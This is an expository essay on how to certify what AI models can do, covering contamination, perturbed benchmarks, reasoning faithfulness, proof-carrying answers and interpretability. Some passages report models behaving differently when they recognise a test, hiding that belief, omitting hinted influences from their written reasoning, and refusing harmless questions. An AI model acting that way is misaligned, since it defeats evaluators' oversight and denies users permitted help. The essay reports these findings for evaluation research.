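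Yang and colleagues then proved that no general formula of this kind can exist for C-RASP, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a whole-number solution. Suppose you could calculate a length such that two programs that agree on all strings up to it agree on every string. You could then compare this program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation. The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions.

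If the transformer rounds inside attention too, a bound does exist, but it can be exponential in the model's size. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With 16 bits, a tester would need a string of at least 65,536 letters to distinguish this transformer from a system that rejects every string.

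Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit bound for such models. Their theorem says that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on every string of length up to C, they give the same outputs on every string of any length. C is the smaller of

C₀ = r(L₁D₁F^(h₁+1) + L₂D₂F^(h₂+1)) + 1

and

C₁ = the number of ways to choose s items from rL₁ + s

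Here L is the number of layers in each model, D is the size of its internal vectors, and h is the size of each attention head. F is how many different values a number inside the model can take. The number of different symbols is s, and r is a constant that depends on the precision. Model 1 is at least as large as model 2.

The theorem holds because these transformers pass through a limited number of internal states and never return to one they have left. If the two models disagree on some long string, removing every symbol that doesn't change the state of the combined system leaves a shorter string on which they still disagree. No chain of states is longer than C, so testing every string up to that length would reveal the disagreement.

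This is an induction with a finite check, but an evaluator can learn very little from it about deployed models. For a model with 16-bit numbers, attention heads of size 64, 100 layers and 100,000 different tokens, both formulas give a length of more than 10^300 tokens, even with r set to 1. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict how the required length grows but don't yet give realistic figures for particular models.

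The assumptions are also restrictive. The models lack the positional encodings that tell most deployed transformers where each token is. The correct answers must come from a transformer of the same kind, and column addition doesn't qualify. If a system reads the columns from right to left, the carry can switch between 0 and 1 any number of times, so the system has to keep returning to states it has left. A transformer in this class can add numbers correctly only up to some length.

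A statistical version of the theorem covers models trained on random strings. It guarantees a low error rate on longer random strings if the training strings are long enough and numerous enough. Making the training strings longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. In one experiment, small transformers had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them only about three times in a million, whereas a string of 75 letters does so about 92% of the time. Adding more short strings therefore does little to show a model what happens once every letter has appeared.

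The same reasoning suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should include some very long questions. But the guarantee covers only average performance on random strings, so a model could meet it and still fail on rare patterns, such as a carry that passes through hundreds of columns.

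## Probing outside the training sample

The guarantees about longer inputs concern models whose training data the researchers knew. Developers of commercial models seldom publish theirs, so an outside evaluator can't measure how far a test question is from what the model has seen. But they can write questions that are less and less likely to resemble the training data, and see where the score falls. For addition, these might be:

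- fresh sums of the usual kind, such as 417 + 268;
- familiar questions with the names, wording or numbers changed;
- sums under a changed rule, such as adding in base 9;
- a new kind of task that draws on addition, such as restoring the missing digits in a smudged sum.

Success further down the list is better evidence of general ability, but failure there is harder to interpret because many people who can add would struggle with the smudged sum.

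### Fresh questions and contamination

A model may do well on a published test because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. This is called *contamination*. The simplest check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

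The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The size of a model's drop shows roughly how much too high its published score was. A model whose score drops can still do more than recite answers. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

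Even if the score doesn't drop, the training data may still be contaminated. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 15% of a test. If it can solve 60% of such problems anyway, memorisation raises its score to 66%. If it can solve 95%, the score rises by less than one point, which is too little to notice. As models improve, contamination therefore becomes harder to detect this way, but it also distorts the score less.

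A more direct sign is the probability a model assigns to the exact text of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Developers can also search their training data for word sequences from a test, though this can miss paraphrases. Keeping the questions secret is safer, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues held back some extra problems in case the others leaked.

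### New names and numbers

Changing the details of an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

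Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), among others, criticized the paper's statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. The paper had found that scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would typically put about 18 points between its best and worst sets. Differences in difficulty between the questions would narrow that range, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are still not surprising.

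Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for the 50 versions of a question being related. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance for four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the reasoning. Only two models had drops that seemed to come purely from repeating learned patterns.

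The other twelve models may still have been affected, since a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a real drop of two or three points. But the result shows why a drop needs further investigation. New numbers can be harder to add, just as the longer numbers in the experiment by Barman and colleagues tested two abilities at once.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Scores again fell sharply, but many of the added clauses were ambiguous, such as one reporting that three of a player's three-point baskets were later counted as two-pointers. On the 117 questions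 whose added clause GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, scores fell by at most two points, which could have been chance.

GPT-4o's recovery suggests that the questions, not just the model, caused much of the original drop. But a language model may label a clause ambiguous because the clause misleads language models, in which case the filter removed the questions that would have exposed this weakness. The two models that checked the clauses disagreed, keeping 12% and 36% of them. Having people solve the questions would have been a better check.

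If a model scores just as well on questions with new names and numbers, its score doesn't depend on the questions' exact text. The score might still depend on the model having seen problems with the same structure in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a template generates only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

### Getting every version right

An average can also hide a model's failures on particular versions of a question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, described earlier, the five best models were nearly perfect on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four related questions in a group correctly four times each.

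Kelly and colleagues also examined how failures were distributed within groups. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail several questions in the same group, since the four differ only in details such as names or layout. This happened less than you might expect. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times running. If failures on the four questions were independent, it would do so for all four questions in a group 77.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 80.5%. For the twelve best models, in most groups with any failure, the model answered three of the four questions correctly on all six tries.

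Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions produced only 11 failures in total. Something in the details of that version must have caused the failures. An evaluator who had tried only the other three would have concluded that the models were reliable.

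The single-try score estimates how often a model will be right on questions like these, which is what matters to someone who asks each question once. The stricter score is closer to worst-case evidence, because one failure in 16 answers counts against the whole group. It matters more when software asks similar questions thousands of times and nobody checks the answers. Small differences in the first score can become large ones in the second. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on whole groups, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

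Even the stricter score covers only four versions of each question. If one in 20 rewordings of a question causes a model to answer wrongly, four random ones will miss the problem 81% of the time. Testing more versions of the same questions could lower the 86% but not raise it. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so neither figure estimates the error rate in everyday use. An evaluator couldn't use either figure in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure, which needs random draws from the scope.

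Repeating a question helps only with errors that don't happen every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. *EarthRecord* (2026) shows a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 226 questions about satellite images three times each. It was right every time on 193, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. If it also gave the same wrong answer each time on those 20, comparing the three attempts would not reveal the errors.

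### Changed rules

Changing a rule tests whether a system knows a procedure or is only familiar with its usual results. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and you carry when a column reaches nine. So 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, because the units add up to nine, and so do the tens once you add the carry. Memorized base-ten sums don't help here, but someone who understands why we carry at ten only has to change one number in the procedure.

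In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this sort of problem, which they called a counterfactual task. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that the model did better than chance at adding in base 9 but far better in base 10. This was good evidence that its skill depended partly on familiar sums, but not that it couldn't add in base 10. People also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar base.

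The choice of questions also affects the result. About a quarter of sums of two-digit numbers in base 9 have the same written answer in base ten (12 + 34 is 46 in both), so a system that ignored the change of base would still get those right. The evaluator should leave those sums out and check that the system has understood the rule, for instance by asking which number follows 18 in base 9. If it doesn't answer 20, its errors in addition may have nothing to do with carrying.

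A high score is strong evidence against memorized answers only while the rule is unfamiliar. Once base 9 has appeared in a well-known test, developers can train on it. An evaluator could instead randomly shuffle the meanings of the ten digits for each test. There are over 3.6 million ways to do this, so a developer would have to teach the model to handle shuffled digits in general. A model that had learned to do so would deserve most of the credit for its high score.

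Newer models can often work with invented rules, such as those of the physical worlds described earlier, but they still sometimes solve the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 8% of the wrong answers in their study to this mistake, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. These errors make up less than 1% of all the answers, though only some of the questions contained such a trap.

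### From orbits to forces

Someone who understands a subject can use what they know on a different kind of task. Isaac Newton's laws explained the planetary orbits that Kepler had described, but they also applied to problems other than predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had also learned laws that apply beyond orbits.

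Their method, the *inductive-bias probe*, looks at how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Choose the states that a model of the domain should distinguish, such as the possible positions in a board game.
2. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. Train the model further on a small number of labelled examples, and record its predictions for other inputs.
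4. Repeat with new random labels. Check whether inputs that lead to the same state usually get the same prediction, and whether inputs that lead to different states often get different ones.

For addition, the state might be the carry. A model that had learned to add by carrying should tend to give the same label to any two sums that produce a carry, whatever the label meant. The earlier compression test instead compared a model's continuations on the task it had already learned.

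Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from the same number of examples, so the examples were sufficient.

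Models trained on the board game Othello also did badly on the probe, although nearly all the moves they predicted were legal. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, which is a sensible shortcut for a model that only has to predict legal moves. But a model can do badly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had already been trained on Othello games and 75.4% of the time if it had not.

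Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit model's trouble to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It never learned this accurately, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and added some noise during training. A model given 100 past positions then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler would have, while one given only the last two positions instead represented the force almost perfectly.

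Both ways of predicting orbits are correct, and the Keplerian model was more accurate over long stretches. A model can therefore fail a probe for Newton's laws because it has learned a different structure that is just as true. But Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the network's internal activity and did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' probe, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian model could apply what it had learned to a new task.

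Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits in five solar systems, with ten labelled values for each, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt never said the values were forces, so the models had to infer which law was relevant before applying it. These models are also more than a year old.

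### When developers can prepare

A test can use tasks so unusual that no model is likely to have practised them. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to do this. The system being tested gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of small game-like environments by acting in them. People could solve all the environments at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as verified by ARC Prize.

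The gap between those two scores shows that each one measures a model together with its setup. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures may not apply when either model is run on a different setup.

The rise from under 1% in eight months is harder to interpret. The models may have become better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, or developers may have trained them on similar games. Keeping the environments secret prevents a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train it on the format. By November, a high score was mainly evidence that a system could handle new environments of a known kind, whereas in March it would have been evidence that the system could handle a kind of task it had never met.

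That is still worth certifying. A child may practise addition before an arithmetic exam because the exam is about addition. Preparation is a problem only when the evaluator wants to draw a wider conclusion, as in Dennett's example of a small town that hires an orchestra to pass for a great city. For that purpose, a test of novelty works best the first time it is used, and a certificate based on one should record when developers first learned of the format. To find out whether the improvement was general, an evaluator would need another kind of task that developers had no chance to prepare for.

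### Questions without agreed answers

Most of these probes rely on right answers, which moral questions often lack. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They propose testing for competence by systematically varying the cases.

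Suppose someone asks whether they may break a promise to meet a friend. The advice should change if their reason is driving a neighbour to hospital rather than watching television, but not if the friend has a different name. People who disagree about how binding promises are can usually agree about which of these details matter, so an evaluator can test whether a system responds to the right ones without settling the moral question. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a similar pair of checks that an AI agent behaves the same after irrelevant changes and differently after relevant ones.

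The system fails the test if its advice changes with the friend's name. If the advice changes only with the reason, the system has passed a useful test, but it could still be applying a bad principle consistently, like the program that doubled every total. The evaluator must also decide which details are relevant, and cultures disagree about some of them, such as how much more we owe to relatives than to strangers. A certificate of moral competence would therefore have to specify the range of moral views that count as acceptable.

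### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model treats test questions the same way as real ones. A model has no obvious reason to do arithmetic differently when tested, but if it can tell that a moral dilemma or security exercise is invented to test it, it may behave better than in real use. The random sample is then no longer representative, even if the evaluator has matched the topics and wording of real requests.

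In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a replayed security test, newer Claude models misbehaved less than an earlier one but said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't show whether their conduct improved or they became better at spotting tests. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by using lightly edited requests from real users. They can also compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

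## Evidence about the procedure behind the answers

If a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, its answers are weaker evidence, and an evaluator has more reason to ask how it produces them. Knowing the procedure can also mean that far fewer questions are needed. For example, a pupil who explains column addition has told the teacher how they would do every sum, including those the teacher will never set.

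### How many questions an explanation replaces

Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate this saving in their second theorem. Suppose a system explains some of its answers by stating a procedure that applies to a share p of the scope. The evaluator works out the average score, s, that the procedure would earn on those questions, and samples only from the rest. If L is the lower limit on the average score for the rest, the lower limit for the whole scope is

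p × s + (1 − p) × L

The upper limit on ridiculous answers works the same way. In both cases, the sample's margin of error applies only to the uncovered part of the scope, so it is multiplied by 1 − p.

The reduction in questions needed depends on how the margin narrows as the sample grows. For an average score, halving the margin takes about four times as many questions, so each remaining question counts for about 1/(1 − p)^2 ordinary ones. If a run of n questions produces no ridiculous answers, the upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. Halving that limit takes only twice as many questions, so each remaining question counts for about 1/(1 − p) ordinary ones.

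In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. The system gives its procedure for multiplication, which we can assume is correct, and averages 0.33 on literature. After 100 literature questions, the lower limit on its average score is 0.22 for literature and 0.61 for the whole scope, about the same as after 400 questions drawn from the whole scope. The explanation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise the score, so the system's overall average of about 0.67 would still fall short of a passing grade of 0.7.

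When testing for ridiculous answers, the explanation saves the evaluator only the multiplication questions. Each literature question counts for two mixed questions, so the evaluator needs about 2,900 literature questions without a ridiculous answer, instead of 5,800 mixed ones. About 2,900 of the mixed questions would have been about literature anyway. The saving becomes very large only when procedures cover nearly the whole scope. If they covered 99% of it, 57 questions would be enough.

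To earn this credit, an explanation has to state an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a precise table. For a factual question like whether John works for a certain company, the procedure could be to look him up in the company's database. A string of plausible sentences doesn't count. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example from ChatGPT in 2023. They told it that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended. Then they asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this, but ChatGPT reasoned step by step that B did, and when challenged, reasoned just as confidently that C did.

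The theorem also assumes that the system used the procedure it stated and would apply it reliably to every other question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the reliability assumption the more optimistic of the two. In their example, a system that slipped and gave ridiculous answers to just one multiplication problem in 1,000 would reach the limit on ridiculous answers. Ruling out that many slips by random testing would take about 2,900 multiplication problems, and the explanation was supposed to make those tests unnecessary. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence that the system follows its procedure.

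### Whether models use the reasoning they write

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

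Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Lie to Me*. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are all approximate because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

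Models' stated reasoning also omits influences that experimenters did not plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on ordinary questions, models sometimes justified answers that came from an unstated bias and sometimes took illogical shortcuts to solve a problem. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

These results don't show how often a model misreports its method of adding. The hint test detects one kind of omission, but a model could mention the hint and still list steps it never used. The experiment with Qwen3-32B described at the start is closer to what an evaluator of addition needs, and most of the model's correct totals there came with a faulty record of the steps.

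*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and others which suggests that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by reading the models' internal activity as they wrote. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the researchers could often detect the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, and stopping the models early cut their output by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, the reduction was at most 30%, because the models needed more of their reasoning to reach the answer.

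An evaluator should therefore ask for working on sums that the model can't do without it. The model may not use its written steps to add 368 and 235, but it probably needs them to add two 100-digit numbers. The evaluator can also alter the working. In 368 + 235, the units produce a carry of 1. If the evaluator changes this to 0 in the model's record and lets it continue, a model that relies on its record will answer 593. If it still answers 603, it has either ignored the written carry or noticed the change and corrected it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' reasoning in this way and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks.

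A related method tests whether a model would apply its stated reasoning elsewhere. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if a model's explanation for carrying is that the units added up to 13, the evaluator can lower one digit so that they add up to 9 and check whether the model stops carrying. This is a good check on whether the explanation predicts behaviour, but each altered sum tests only one more case, so it doesn't establish that the model would use the rule every time.

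Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, evaluators will have to use harder problems that the models can't solve without writing out the steps.

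### Programs with proofs

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the model write a program and letting an ordinary computer run it, so that the answer does come from the stated procedure. Young cites a system by Lyu and colleagues that translates questions into Python or another formal language, and notes that the approach fails for open-ended questions that nobody can translate. Even for arithmetic, the model still has to translate correctly. If it reads a question about a total as one about a difference, the program will give the wrong answer even though it subtracts correctly.

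For the strictest guarantee, the model can also write a formal proof that the program is correct for every input. A proof checker, a small and well-tested program, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. For column addition, the specification is that the output equals x + y for all whole numbers x and y, and the proof is the induction over columns given earlier. If the checker accepts the proof, no test questions are needed. This still assumes that the checker works, that the specification matches what people want, and that the computer runs the verified program with enough memory.

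This certificate covers the whole unbounded domain, but it applies only to the program. The model that wrote the program might have copied it from a textbook, and might still wrongly answer 503 when asked for 368 + 235 without running it. That doesn't matter to a user who always runs the program. Writing the program is some evidence that the model understands addition, and Choi would count the ability to build such a procedure as closer to understanding than the ability to use one. The evidence would be stronger if the model had to write a program for an operation the evaluator had just invented, and prove it correct.

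A proof can also accompany each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the equation

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

A checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6. This checker would reject any wrong answer. If the model answered 3, no such equation would exist, because every combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

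An evaluator can trust an answer that passes without assuming anything about the model or the source of the questions. But the guarantee applies to one answer at a time and doesn't show that the model can prove the next one. Amit and colleagues' model failed to prove some of its answers. An evaluator still has to use random questions to estimate how often the model succeeds.

This division of labour suits Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition well. If the system replaces every unproved answer with "I don't know", and that reply earns at least some credit, it never gives a ridiculous answer. The evaluator can then skip the 5,800 questions needed to show that ridiculous answers are rare and measure only the average score, which may take a few hundred. But it is hard to find domains where a checker exists; a doctor, for example, can't attach a checkable proof to a diagnosis.

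### Circuits for addition

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on what the model writes. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's learned algorithm from its weights and internal activity. A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out a particular task.

One of the most complete accounts so far is of a small transformer that adds. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network they had trained on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combines the two angles using identities such as

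cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. With a single w the highest score hardly stands out. For w = 2π/113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore uses several values of w and adds up the scores, since only the right answer scores 1 for all of them.

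The idea would work for a clock of any size, but the network can't apply it to other sizes because it has learned an angle for each of 113 symbols and has no input for a 114th number. An evaluator also wouldn't need the circuit to certify this network, since a computer could test all 12,769 possible sums in moments.

The circuits in language models look less tidy. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, whose "bag of heuristics" was mentioned earlier, studied arithmetic with numbers short enough for a model to read as single tokens. They traced most of the models' success to neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer falling within a certain range or a number ending in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. Such a collection can be accurate on the numbers it covers, but it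 provides no method for longer ones. The ranges that separate the answers to short sums would be far too coarse for longer sums, so the model would need many more of them.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two pathways, one for the rough total and one for the last digit. This method has a similar limit. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true total. For 368 + 235, an estimate of "about 600" and a last digit of 3 would leave both 593 and 603 plausible. Each extra digit requires an estimate ten times as precise relative to the total, so the method would soon fail unless the model had another way to find the middle digits.

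These circuits produce an answer in a single step. A model that writes out the columns needs to add only two digits and a carry at each step, and even a bag of heuristics could get all 200 possible cases right. Whether the model could add longer numbers would depend on the circuits that find the next pair of digits, which are also the most likely to depend on position. An evaluator using internal evidence to certify long addition would do well to study those circuits first.

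### Compact proofs

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a network contains a particular circuit. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. They point out that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

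*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove how accurate the network is. A wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. Each model's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from the positions in the list. The weight on a number more than triples when the number goes up by one, so almost all the weight goes to the largest number, which the model copies to its output.

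The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every list. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that attention is an average. For example, they proved that the model must get the list 10, 25, 60, 40 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These keep the largest number, 60, and the last number, 40, but use at most one other value, as in 10, 10, 60, 40 or 25, 25, 60, 40. The proof checks the simpler lists, assuming the least favourable order, and counts the model as wrong on any list it can't settle.

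Still shorter proofs avoid checking combinations of three values and rely more heavily on the explanation:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three values | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three values | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of worst cases | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

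The proof with three values takes about four million times fewer calculations than testing every list and loses less than five percentage points. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. There are about 10^36 possible lists of 20 numbers, but the work for this proof grows roughly with the square of the length, so lists of 20 take about 25 times as much work as lists of four.

The proof's 4.7% limit on errors is weaker than the 3% limit that a hundred correct answers to random lists would give with 95% confidence. But the proof's limit is certain because it doesn't depend on a sample, and the calculation also identifies lists on which the model is certain to be right. The proof doesn't cover longer lists, because each of these models accepts only one length. To certify an unbounded domain this way, someone would have to show that the circuit does the same thing at every position and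 combine that with an induction.

The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out part of the model. In these models, one pattern accounts for most of the attention and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the answers in practice, but a proof has to allow for its worst possible effect. If 1,000 unexplained parts can each move a score up or down by 1 at random, their combined effect is typically about 32, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 1,000. When the parts multiply one another, as in successive layers, the worst case grows even faster. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

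Analyzing each part of the model separately causes a similar loss. One part may do worst when some number in the list is 10, and another when the same number is 50. A proof that takes the worst case for each has to allow for an impossible input in which the number is both 10 and 50. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by first moving the average effect of one part into the other, which raised the guarantee in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

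Later work has extended the method to more interesting operations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved limits on the accuracy of networks that combine permutations, such as reorderings of four or five objects. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained informative proofs for modular addition and found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that people have had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper suggests training a *crosscoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and then finding a standard way to turn any crosscoder into a proof.

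Compact proofs also partly address a problem raised in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* proposes that developers of powerful models should have to show that they understand their models, but notes that nobody knows what proving this would look like. One concern is that an existing method would accept the trivial explanation that every part of the model matters for everything. Under Gross and colleagues' approach, that explanation doesn't help the developer, because it leaves them with the longest possible proof.

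### How complete an account can be

No one has come close to such a proof for a large language model. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years mainly toward the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

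*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more successful newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains one copy of the model to describe a snapshot of the activity in words, and another to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is useful to an evaluator worried about whether a test was representative. But the training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true, and Lindsey says tools of this type aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

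Some researchers are much more hopeful about understanding the mechanisms. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated jobs. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that short descriptions of neurons in language models predict when those neurons fire.

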